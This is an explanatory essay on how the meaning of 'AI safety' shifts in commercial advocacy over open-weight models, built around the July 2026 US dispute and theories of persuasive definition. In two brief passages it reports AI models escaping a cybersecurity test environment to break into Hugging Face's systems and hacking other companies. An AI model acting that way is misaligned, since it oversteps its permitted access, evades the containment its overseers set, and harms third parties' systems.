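# How the meaning of AI safety shifts in commercial advocacy

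## The companies in the argument and how they make their case

Companies that build, supply, host or finance artificial intelligence take part in debates over AI law, and much of what they tell governments concerns safety, security and risk. Researchers use the same words for questions such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developers can keep it under control. A company that uses these words to argue for or against a law usually also has sales at stake, so readers have to work out whether it means the same thing by them as a researcher would.

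The largest recent dispute of this kind broke out in the United States in July 2026, over AI models that anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had released such a model, Kimi K3, which came close to the best American ones, and some US officials wanted to restrict such Chinese models. Within three weeks, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter against restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to sign and published its own position.

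### Open-weight and closed models

Training a large language model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output becomes useful. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that developers can publish weights without the full training code or dataset, so the common label "open source" can overstate what they have released. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, either a chat application or an interface that other software sends requests to. OpenAI's flagship GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are closed.

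A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It may be open-weight or closed, and people can disagree about whether a given model qualifies. Journalists widely described Kimi K3 as close to the American frontier. But the British and American government testing institutes jointly evaluated its skill at cyberattack and defence and placed it significantly below other frontier models, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

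The owner of a closed model keeps nearly full control after release. It can watch how customers use the model, refuse requests, change the model overnight or withdraw it. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In October, Anthropic stopped users from altering their conversation history with Claude, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The aim was to hinder distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Sellers of closed models worry about distillation partly because they cannot recall outputs that a rival has already collected.

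The developer of an open-weight model keeps much less control over it. It can publish a better version, delete the file from its own page, or sell access to the model on its own servers. Moonshot sells access, and Scientific American reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that demand for K3 was so heavy the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. A developer can also attach a licence. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. But a licence only helps against companies that a court can reach, and the developer cannot see who is running the copies.

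Both sides in the July dispute accepted that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signed letter that Microsoft published, concedes this and adds that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that no one can withdraw released weights. The two sides disagreed about what follows from this.

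### What each party sells

| Party | Main income | What restrictions on open weights would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chip maker) | Chips and other hardware for training and running AI | Reduce demand, since fewer organisations would run models of their own |
| Microsoft, Amazon (cloud providers) | Rented computing and paid access to models on their platforms | Shrink the choice of models they can offer, and the computing that customers rent to run them |
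| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator (investors in start-ups) | Stakes in young companies, many of which build on other firms' models | Raise costs for those companies and leave fewer open-weight developers to invest in |
| Hugging Face (host of open models) | Paid accounts and computing around a free public library of models | Empty part of the library; a broad rule would threaten the whole business |
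| OpenAI, Anthropic (sellers of closed models) | Subscriptions and paid access to their models | Remove cheaper rivals, but perhaps slow the spread of AI among customers |
| Google (seller of closed models and cloud provider) | Advertising, cloud computing and paid access to its models | Protect its model sales and cost it some cloud business |

Nvidia's position is the simplest because it profits from every additional model that needs chips, whoever made it, as Axios observed in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. It is less clear whether sellers of closed models would benefit from restrictions on open ones. Open models push prices down, and The Decoder concluded that restrictions on the Chinese ones would protect the market dominance of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Axios noted that restrictions could also make AI more expensive, limit adoption and reduce the same companies'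 margins.

Several companies have a stake in both open and closed models. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), so it earns from the success of a closed model. Amazon's cloud business has also offered OpenAI's open-weight models since August 2025, according to a news report that the blog Awesome Capital (2025) reposted. OpenAI therefore has a small open-weight line alongside its closed one.

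People in the dispute often confused two kinds of restriction. A rule against all open weights would affect everyone who hosts, adapts or builds on them, while a rule against Chinese models alone would spare American open-weight developers and might even bring them customers. In mid-2026 the two rules differed less in practice than this suggests because, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the best open models and the best Chinese models were largely the same.

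### How the case reaches lawmakers

An advocacy document is a public letter, policy filing, testimony or position statement meant to influence law or regulation. Each type has its own readers, who affect how precise the wording has to be.

A coalition letter is short and has many signatories. Officials, journalists and companies still deciding whether to sign all read it. Since every signatory has to accept the same text, the wording tends to be general, and nobody has to answer questions about it afterwards.

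A policy filing is a written comment to a government body that has asked for views. Its main readers are the officials drafting a rule, who want details such as the models and tests involved and the cost. Companies usually file in their own name and agencies commonly publish the filings, so they are useful for comparing what a company asked for in different years.

When a company's representative testifies, legislators on the committee can ask follow-up questions in public. Their staff and the press read the transcript, and a witness who lies to the US Congress risks prosecution.

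A company can also write a draft bill and hand it to legislators' staff, often without publishing it. The draft has to turn a general word into a definition. How it defines a "covered" model can decide which companies pay for compliance, and few people outside the legislature see that wording before the bill appears.

Company statements, on a corporate website or an executive's social media account, have the widest audience, including customers, employees, reporters and officials. In 2026 the audience also included prospective shareholders, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market. It can be hard to tell when an employee speaks for the firm. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, used X to attack the idea of a world dominated by open-weight models around the time OpenAI signed the letter supporting such models.

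Companies on both sides also lobby in private. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked out a response through messages, phone calls and video conferences. An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios, for *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), that every three to five months leading labs or their allies brought forward an idea for banning open-source models. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban. His denial and the *Times* account can both be true, since a company can seek limits on Chinese developers without asking for a ban on open weights.

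### The summer of 2026

US officials had considered acting against Chinese models well before Kimi K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department weighed putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to export to. Other officials discussed a public advisory, an executive order that would make American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches, and new supply-chain rules. Colleagues who feared the measures would harm innovation stopped all of them, according to Axios. O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports that on 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, issued a memo against the foreign exploitation of American models. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that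 by mid-June an interagency panel had approved Entity List entries for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but the administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a different proposal. He called for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight that would test frontier models before release, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war*.

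Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights on 27 July. Most of the argument about K3 took place in those eleven days, before anyone outside the company could download it. On 17 July China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke in favour of international openness in AI at a conference in Shanghai. On 19 July David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios reported the next day that momentum for a ban on Chinese models was building again inside the administration.

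Over the following days Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctions and Entity List designations for such conduct. Both men distinguished such distillation from open-weight development, which the administration said it supported. The joint British and American evaluation of K3 came out on 23 July. Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, as Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

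That same month, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both sides of the argument later cited the incident.

The letter appeared on Friday 24 July. Microsoft shepherded it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. Its signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and presented openness as a way to promote safety as well as competition.

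Counts of the signatories differ because the list kept growing:

- On 24 July it had about 25 names, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz, as Lichtenberg reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026).
- Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. For the period up to 27 July Cybersecurity Dive gave a total of 76 and PPC Land one of 77.
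- Willison found 235 on 2 August.
- Microsoft reported more than 270 companies and organisations as of 3 August.

The long list includes Amazon and Y Combinator, along with firms such as Spotify, Uber and Comcast, which are better known for using AI than for developing it. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios.

On Monday 27 July, Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). The same day, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for cyber defence, with 37 founding companies by Cybersecurity Dive's count. The Decoder later reported more than 230 members, but that figure is so close to the letter's own count in early August that it may belong to the letter. Amodei also published Anthropic's statement that day. He rejected a ban and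 asked for tighter chip controls on China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

On 28 July Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a case for giving everyone access to powerful AI. The same day, employees of the frontier labs released a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It had 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's, when Willison wrote on 2 August. On 29 July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters at the Capitol that his researchers had helped shape the petition.

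In the first week of August, the White House settled part of the matter with a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Officials wrote into it that nothing there restricts open models once they are released. The White House did not plan to publish the text, and it left the treatment of Chinese models undecided. The Decoder reported that after the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration shelved the harsher options for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei and Sacks were still arguing in public posts in mid-August, now over whether AI needs a regulatory agency, which Sacks called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences.

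On 24 July, the date of the letter, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. The public learned of the order only on 19 October, as TechSpot reported in *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), so an American firm that adapts DeepSeek's weights may lose federal customers. As of 15 October, Zhou wrote, the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. On 16 November the Commerce Department instead issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce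 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

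## What AI safety means, and how its meaning can shift

The companies that signed the July letter presented openness as a way to promote safety. Anthropic, which did not sign, asked for mandatory safety testing. Researchers have never agreed on what safety means, so each side could appeal to a respectable use of the word. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation, no single concise definition exists. Some participants thought of safety as keeping a machine within permitted states, such as preventing a drone from hitting the ceiling. Others meant that a system can withstand an attacker with specified abilities. Still others considered the people around the system, who may feel unsafe even if it passes every engineering test.

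### A broad definition and a narrower habit

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the Safety Conception, a simple definition under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definition treats all kinds of harm alike, so it includes studies of biased hiring software as well as studies of whether a model could help terrorists.

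They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but work with a different one. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the manifest concept, which people think they are applying, and the operative concept, which determines how they apply the word in particular cases. In AI safety, they argue, the operative concept often covers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and they call this the Catastrophic Conception.

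Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence is mostly textual. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) presents the AI safety problem as the possibility that advanced systems will threaten human survival or permanently disempower us. Wikipedia's article on AI safety starts with accidents and misuse, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Such quotations are more direct evidence of how people describe the field than of how they classify particular cases, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not count papers or grants. However, they recommend that AI labs stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which suggests that the division exists in practice.

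*Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to classify research and so needed a written definition of safety. It adopted the sense it calls institutionally dominant in frontier developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which these companies set out how they will manage severe risks. In that sense, AI safety covers work on aligning very capable systems (getting their goals and behaviour to match what people want), understanding their inner workings and protecting them, so that they do not escape human control, help someone build weapons of mass destruction or cause some other catastrophe. Under this definition, a paper on racial bias in a language model is classified as "ethics" unless it treats bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that its result on where race research ends up therefore follows partly from the definition.

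*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the narrower sense to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned that worry into a technical programme. Its five problems were harmful side effects, systems that game their reward, supervision that takes too many resources to do thoroughly, dangerous exploration, and failure when conditions differ from training. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was its first author. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the same paper for the broad definition, since it concerns unintended and harmful behaviour from poor design, whatever the scale of the harm.

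*AI Safety* (Deepak P., 2024) gives an example of what the narrow sense leaves out. A computer rejects someone's job application for reasons that correlate with race or gender. The software has no bug, and nobody has hacked it. The applicant may never find out why they were rejected, because the software does not explain its decisions and the usual notions of AI safety do not require it to. Deepak P. feared that "safe AI" would become a respectable label for systems that do this every day.

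Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that a definition limited to future catastrophes would let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. But they mainly ask which concept of AI safety would serve us best, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. A good concept should explain why the field's standard research belongs together and help to reduce harm.

They have a strong case on the first count. Most technical work in the field uses existing models and applies to harms of any size. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what its training text contains.

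The argument about reducing harm is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities and conclude that the best one ranks projects purely by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. That conclusion is true almost by stipulation. Real funders can't rank projects that well, and a field that specialises in rare, enormous disasters might catch some that a general field would neglect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority wherever it deserved it. They also suspect that such work will turn out to have no special claim to priority, but they offer no measurements.

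Even the broad definition has limits, which its defenders point out. It largely excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power through AI, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and work on systems that help people flourish. Because it classifies research projects by their aims, it also gives legislators no standard for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

### Safety as a property of a whole system

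Engineers have a general standard for safety. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide, something is safe when it carries no intolerable risk, and the size of a risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that safety therefore depends on what a society is willing to tolerate, which can't be determined by examining the machine.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on system safety, a discipline that the engineer Nancy Leveson pioneered and that has dealt with software for decades. It treats safety as a property of a whole system in operation, including the operators, procedures and surroundings, with an AI model as one component. Engineers can measure a component's reliability, but reliability is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. A facial recognition system that identifies people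 almost perfectly can do harm in malicious hands because it is so accurate. Aviation can use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by 96 experts. Its glossary defines the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Yet its list of risks also covers labour markets, market concentration and copyright. A model that gave only harmless answers could still put people out of work, so the glossary's definition is too narrow to cover all the risks the report lists.

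A related complaint is that some definitions of AI safety rest on the designer's intentions. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines AI safety as ensuring that systems function as intended throughout their lifecycle, while mitigating risks and preventing harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) counters that meeting the designer's intent is a matter of requirements, and that a system can satisfy well-meant specifications and still hurt people. Alignment is insufficient for the same reason. The objection applies to only half of the control-theory definition, which also mentions preventing harm. It still matters a good deal for advocacy, because a company that equates safety with intended behaviour decides what was intended and so judges its own product.

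Two other works extend this argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that there is no standard method for assessing "general" safety, because hazards depend on context. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, calls for thresholds of acceptable risk suited to each sector. These two and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* contain nearly the same sentence about the many definitions in AI, so they are better treated as one line of criticism than as three independent ones.

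The system view is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which are used in thousands of settings their developers never see. Dobbe therefore calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. But a regulator who has to decide about such a model before its release needs something to examine. Some properties of the model alone also matter in many settings, such as whether it can give working instructions for making a pathogen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no precedent for harms from autonomous systems that pursue goals of their own.

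For comparing companies' claims, a useful working definition of AI safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by an AI system, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The word "unacceptable" comes from engineering. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts safety to unintended harm, but the definition here includes intended harm because much of the dispute over open weights concerns people who would use a model to do harm on purpose. Security means the protection of a system, a population or a state against deliberate attack, and it overlaps with safety.

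### Six questions for the word "safe"

This working sense leaves open six questions that a speaker who calls a model safe has to answer: harm to whom, from which system, by what path, compared with what, on what evidence, and judged by whom. Suppose, in an invented example, that three people say "this model is safe" about the same model.

| Question | Its developer | A public health official | A hospital manager |
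|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to whom? | Users of the company's chatbot | The general public | Patients in the emergency department |
| From which system? | The model behind the company's filters | The bare weights, after someone has removed the refusals | The model inside software that ranks patients by urgency, with nurses checking |
| By what path? | Offensive or dangerous answers to ordinary requests | A user with bad intentions learns to make a pathogen | A wrong ranking that no nurse notices |
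| Compared with what? | Last year's version | The same user with a search engine and older models | Nurses working without the software |
| On what evidence? | 10,000 test requests | Trials in which volunteers work with and without the model | Six months of patient records |
| Judged by whom? | The company | A government testing institute | The hospital's safety board |

None of the three claims follows from another. The developer can be right even if the official is wrong, because the company's filters do not come with downloaded weights. The hospital manager can be right even if the other two are wrong, because the nurses catch the model's mistakes and no patient asks it about pathogens.

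Whether the hospital software is safe can depend on how often nurses miss urgent cases without it. If the software misses two in a hundred, it saves lives in a hospital where nurses alone miss three, but leads to more deaths in one where they miss one.

People can leave some of the questions unanswered without hiding anything. Inside the hospital, everyone knows which patients and software the manager means. Problems start when such a statement reaches people who don't know the context. A company's press office may take "the model is safe" from a technical report on 10,000 test requests and put it in a letter to legislators, who will probably read it as a claim about the public's safety.

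### How a word changes its meaning

The philosopher Charles Stevenson described one such change in his 1938 essay "Persuasive Definitions", reprinted in *Facts and Values*. Many words both describe something and carry a feeling about it. A persuasive definition changes what the word describes but keeps the approval or alarm it carries, which redirects people's attitudes.

Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired those qualities, so the word became a compliment. They then applied it to others they admired, until no one was quite sure what it required. A man who cared more for imaginative sensitivity then announced that sensitivity was the true meaning of culture, though nobody had used the word in exactly that sense before. Listeners who accepted his definition moved their admiration from reading to sensitivity, and because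 the word was already vague, they might not notice that anyone had influenced them. Stevenson thought that the words "real" and "true" were often signs of such definitions.

"Safety" is easy to redefine in advocacy because almost everybody wants it and few people could define it. An advocate might say that true AI safety is national leadership, or that real safety means letting everyone look inside the model. Either claim benefits from the approval people already attach to the word because of things like seat belts and drug trials. Leadership or inspection may reduce harm, but the advocate still has to show that it does.

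Stevenson did not condemn persuasive definitions as such. Nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet" wanted readers to think less of him, but they were also pointing to something that most poetry has and Pope's lacks. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from the French national research centre CNRS, objects that Stevenson was unfair to people who propose new definitions, because those who insist on the traditional one are trying to persuade just as hard. Likewise, the catastrophic sense of AI safety is no more neutral than the broad one, since each steers money and attention towards some harms and away from others.

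Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, proposes that for a persuasive definition to be legitimate, the speaker must make clear which theory the new sense depends on and justify using the old word instead of a new one. The new sense should also keep some core of the old one. Astronomers who put the sun at the centre changed the definition of "planet", but they could show that they still meant the same objects by pointing at them. The more serious a definition's consequences, the more justification the speaker owes. Gandhi's remark that in a true victory the defeated feel no hatred needs little, since it only invites people to think, whereas a definition that determines which products are legal needs a great deal. Aberdein also warns that the charge of persuasive definition is much easier to make than to rebut, and that without a criterion anyone could use it to discredit reasonable arguments.

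#### Contested concepts

Some disputes about a word never end, even when everyone uses it in good faith. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave art, democracy and social justice as examples. To show how this can happen, he imagined a championship in a game like skittles. One team relies on speed, others on direction or spin. The game has no points or referees, and "the champions" are the team that plays best. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions and can give good reasons for it.

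Gallie set seven conditions for a contested concept. The word must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and it must be open to unpredictable change. Each party must know that others contest its use of the word and must understand something of their criteria. The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. All the parties must accept the authority of a common exemplar, an original achievement that they are trying to carry on, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop it. Democracy roughly meets these conditions. Some people stress the majority's power to choose and remove governments, others stress equal access to office or constant participation, and all look back to a long tradition of revolt against inequality.

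AI safety meets most of Gallie's conditions for a contested concept. People use the word as praise, they rank its parts differently, and each new model changes what safety demands. A common exemplar is harder to find. Dobbe looks back to engineers who learned to keep software-controlled systems from hurting people, while the tradition that runs from Bostrom and Yudkowsky starts with arguments about machines more capable than their makers. If the two share only a word, then by Gallie's analysis "AI safety" is a confusing term for two concepts, and the remedy is to use two terms. It seems more likely that they share a good deal. Both aim to protect people from damage that a technology's makers did not intend, and Gallie allowed that art has several independent traditions. In that case the dispute over the word is real and can do some good. Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as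 contested would see rival uses as a permanent source of useful criticism and argue better as a result.

#### Equivocation

Equivocation occurs when a word changes meaning within a single argument, either between two premises or between a premise and the conclusion, so that the conclusion only appears to follow. Here is an invented example: "Governments should allow safe models. Our model refused 99 per cent of the harmful requests in our tests, so it is safe. Governments should therefore allow our model."

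In the opening sentence "safe" means free from unacceptable harm, and in the next it means good at refusing test requests. Replacing the word with its meaning in each sentence makes the gap clear, because someone still has to show that a model that refuses test requests will cause no unacceptable harm in use. That may be true, but the argument gives no reason to believe it. *The Conscience Fallacy* makes a similar complaint about frontier developers' safety frameworks. It argues that these frameworks are a kind of security, because they enforce boundaries the developers wrote themselves, and that evidence that the boundaries hold is then treated as evidence of safety.

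The shift can also occur between two speakers, as in a case Stevenson describes. Two men argue about whether a law is just. By "just", one means that the law leads to consequences A and B, and the other means B and C. As long as they disagree only about B, neither is likely to notice that they use the word differently. The difference becomes clear once they discuss C. Firms that mean different things by safety can likewise all sign a coalition letter with a sentence in favour of it, and they discover the difference when an official turns the sentence into a rule.

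### Telling a shift from an honest disagreement

A company that has distorted a word's meaning and a company that sincerely holds an unusual view may write identical sentences. To tell them apart, a reader has to look at what else each company has said and done. Three tests are useful for this.

One test of a safety definition is whether the speaker applies it to its own products. The CNRS entry calls a persuasive definition ad hoc, meaning built with a particular case already in mind. A definition of "unsafe" that covers a rival's product but not the speaker's similar one looks ad hoc. Some exemptions are innocent, however. A definition that counts only the dangers of losing control over weights will exempt every model that stays on its owner's servers, and that may simply reflect the facts. In such cases, it helps to ask whether any finding could make the speaker's own product count as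 unsafe.

To tell whether a speaker keeps its definition of AI safety when its interests change, readers need documents from before and after the change. A new definition may have a good explanation, since evidence and models change, but someone who has honestly changed their mind can normally name the evidence that persuaded them.

One question that follows from Aberdein's criterion is whether the speaker states the definition openly. Readers who know what a company means by "safe" can reject the definition, or accept it and still reject the argument.

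An invented company sells a chatbot for medical questions. A state legislature proposes to make such companies liable when their products recommend wrong doses. The company testifies that AI safety concerns catastrophic misuse, and that wrong doses are a matter of product quality, which existing law covers. Two years later, a cheaper competitor arrives. The company then asks the regulator to take the competitor's chatbot off the market as unsafe because it recommends wrong doses. It does not mention its earlier testimony, or that its own chatbot makes such mistakes about as often. The company fails all three tests, and it widened "safety" to include wrong doses when doing so became profitable.

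In another invented case, two firms disagree about a bill that would require a government test before the release of any large model. A firm that makes hospital software opposes it. The firm tells the committee that a model can only be judged safe for a particular use, and that a general test would give hospitals false confidence. It has said so for years, and it lost a contract because it refuses to call its own software safe until a hospital has tried it on its own wards. The other firm, which sells a large closed model, supports the bill. Its published definition of safety is that a model cannot give serious help with weapons, and it once delayed a release because its own model failed the test for this. The bill would cost the hospital firm money and might burden the other firm's smaller rivals, but each firm has kept to its definition of safety even when that hurt its business. They disagree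 about which harms matter most and about what a test of a model can predict. Evidence could bring them closer on the second question, for instance a comparison of test results with what later happened in hospitals.

The tests concern only how a speaker uses a word, so a speaker can pass them all with a poor definition, or with a good definition and false facts. They can also be hard to apply, as when a company has published too little over the years to compare.

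### Why a motive does not refute an argument

The chatbot company had an obvious motive and changed its definition of safety to suit it. But its competitor's chatbot may still be recommending dangerous doses, and a regulator who dismissed the complaint because of its source could leave patients at risk. The company's conduct is a reason to extend the complaint to its own product.

A commercial interest in a claim is not enough to refute it. In the July dispute, Nvidia gains when governments leave open weights alone, and sellers of closed models may gain when governments restrict them. If commercial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would be false that a given restriction reduces harm and also false that it does not, which is a contradiction.

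Gallie observed that when a practical dispute never ends, people usually attribute it to a clash of interests or tastes and dismiss the reasons on each side as rationalisation or special pleading. He granted that they are usually wise to see such a clash, but argued that some endless disputes are genuine and rest on respectable arguments. A person's background may explain why one side of democracy appeals to them more than another, but we can still ask how good their reasons are. One sign of a good reason is that it carries some weight even with opponents it doesn't persuade. Someone who is wavering and changes sides because of such a reason may therefore be acting rationally.

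A speaker's motive matters when the only evidence for a claim is the speaker's word. If a company says its model passed tests it will not publish, readers who know what it sells have reason to trust it less. Once the company publishes the tests, other people can repeat them and use its motive to decide what to check first, such as which requests it chose and which comparison it left out.

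## The claim that open models are safer

Most of the July 2026 letter concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own AI, but Willison read it as an attempt to discourage officials from restricting open models over "safety" concerns. The signatories wrote that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", a stronger claim than that the danger is tolerable.

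### The argument in the letter

The safety argument takes up two paragraphs of the text that Microsoft published. Set out in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. People who attack computer networks now use advanced AI.
2. Defenders therefore need models of comparable ability, so that they can detect attacks, simulate them and respond.
3. Many teams can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it, as programmers have long done with open-source software.
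4. Keeping a model closed does not make it safe. Outsiders can breach or misuse it, and it can fail without anyone outside the company noticing.
5. Openness may therefore be an important path to AI safety and security.

The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and they want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They concede that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, but say banning release would be the wrong remedy because defenders need capable models too.

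That reply works against a ban but is weak against milder measures. If a government tests models before release, defenders lose access only to the ones that fail, and the signatories themselves praise rigorous evaluation.

The signatories also never say that defenders will gain more from a release than attackers, who can download the same weights, yet a release makes the public safer only if that is true. In the sentences about attackers, the model is a tool for protecting a network, while the sentences about examiners are about faults in the model itself. The conclusion uses the phrase "safety and security" for both.

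### Earlier versions of the claim

The 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published by Firefox maker Mozilla, calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its 1,821 signatories, who signed as individuals, included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, and people from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. They accepted that malicious users could abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary technology, and they argued from history that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They wanted independent research, more newcomers to the field, and regulators with tools to monitor large AI systems. They acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should manage and release open-source AI.

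Mozilla (2024) joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in asking the White House and Congress to use "great caution" when deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models.

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued on behalf of Meta, which was releasing its Llama models with open weights, that open models are safer. His essay separated unintentional harm from deliberate misuse. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quotes him as writing that unintentional harm covered most of people's worries, and that open models should be significantly safer in this respect because more people could scrutinise them. For harm in general, he proposed asking whether a model helps more than information that people can quickly find online, according to Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. He also argued that closing models would not keep them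 from China. Hasnain's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* reproduces Zuckerberg's statement that a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy to steal.

LWN (2024), a news site for free-software developers, reported Mark Zuckerberg's view that open-source AI "will be safer than the alternatives" and remarked that it was debatable whether Llama was open source.

Zuckerberg's comparison with online information made a release look harmless when a model mostly repeated what a search would find, but models have improved since then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The report adds that AI systems can now supply some of the practical know-how that people usually acquire only through laboratory work.

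Meta's position moved as well. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that AI far beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases. But by August 2026 Meta had released a new open model, Muse Glimmer, and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported criticism from Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. His question applies equally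 to closed models, because he objects to building such systems at all.

The July 2026 letter repeats the 2023 claim about scrutiny, and Mozilla, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation back it again, this time as organisations. The 2023 statement included a role for regulators in monitoring large AI systems, whereas the 2026 letter mainly asks policymakers for shared resources and restraint. It also adds the argument that defenders need open models because attackers have AI. Hugging Face had provided an example of this eight days before the letter was published.

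### How Hugging Face used an open model

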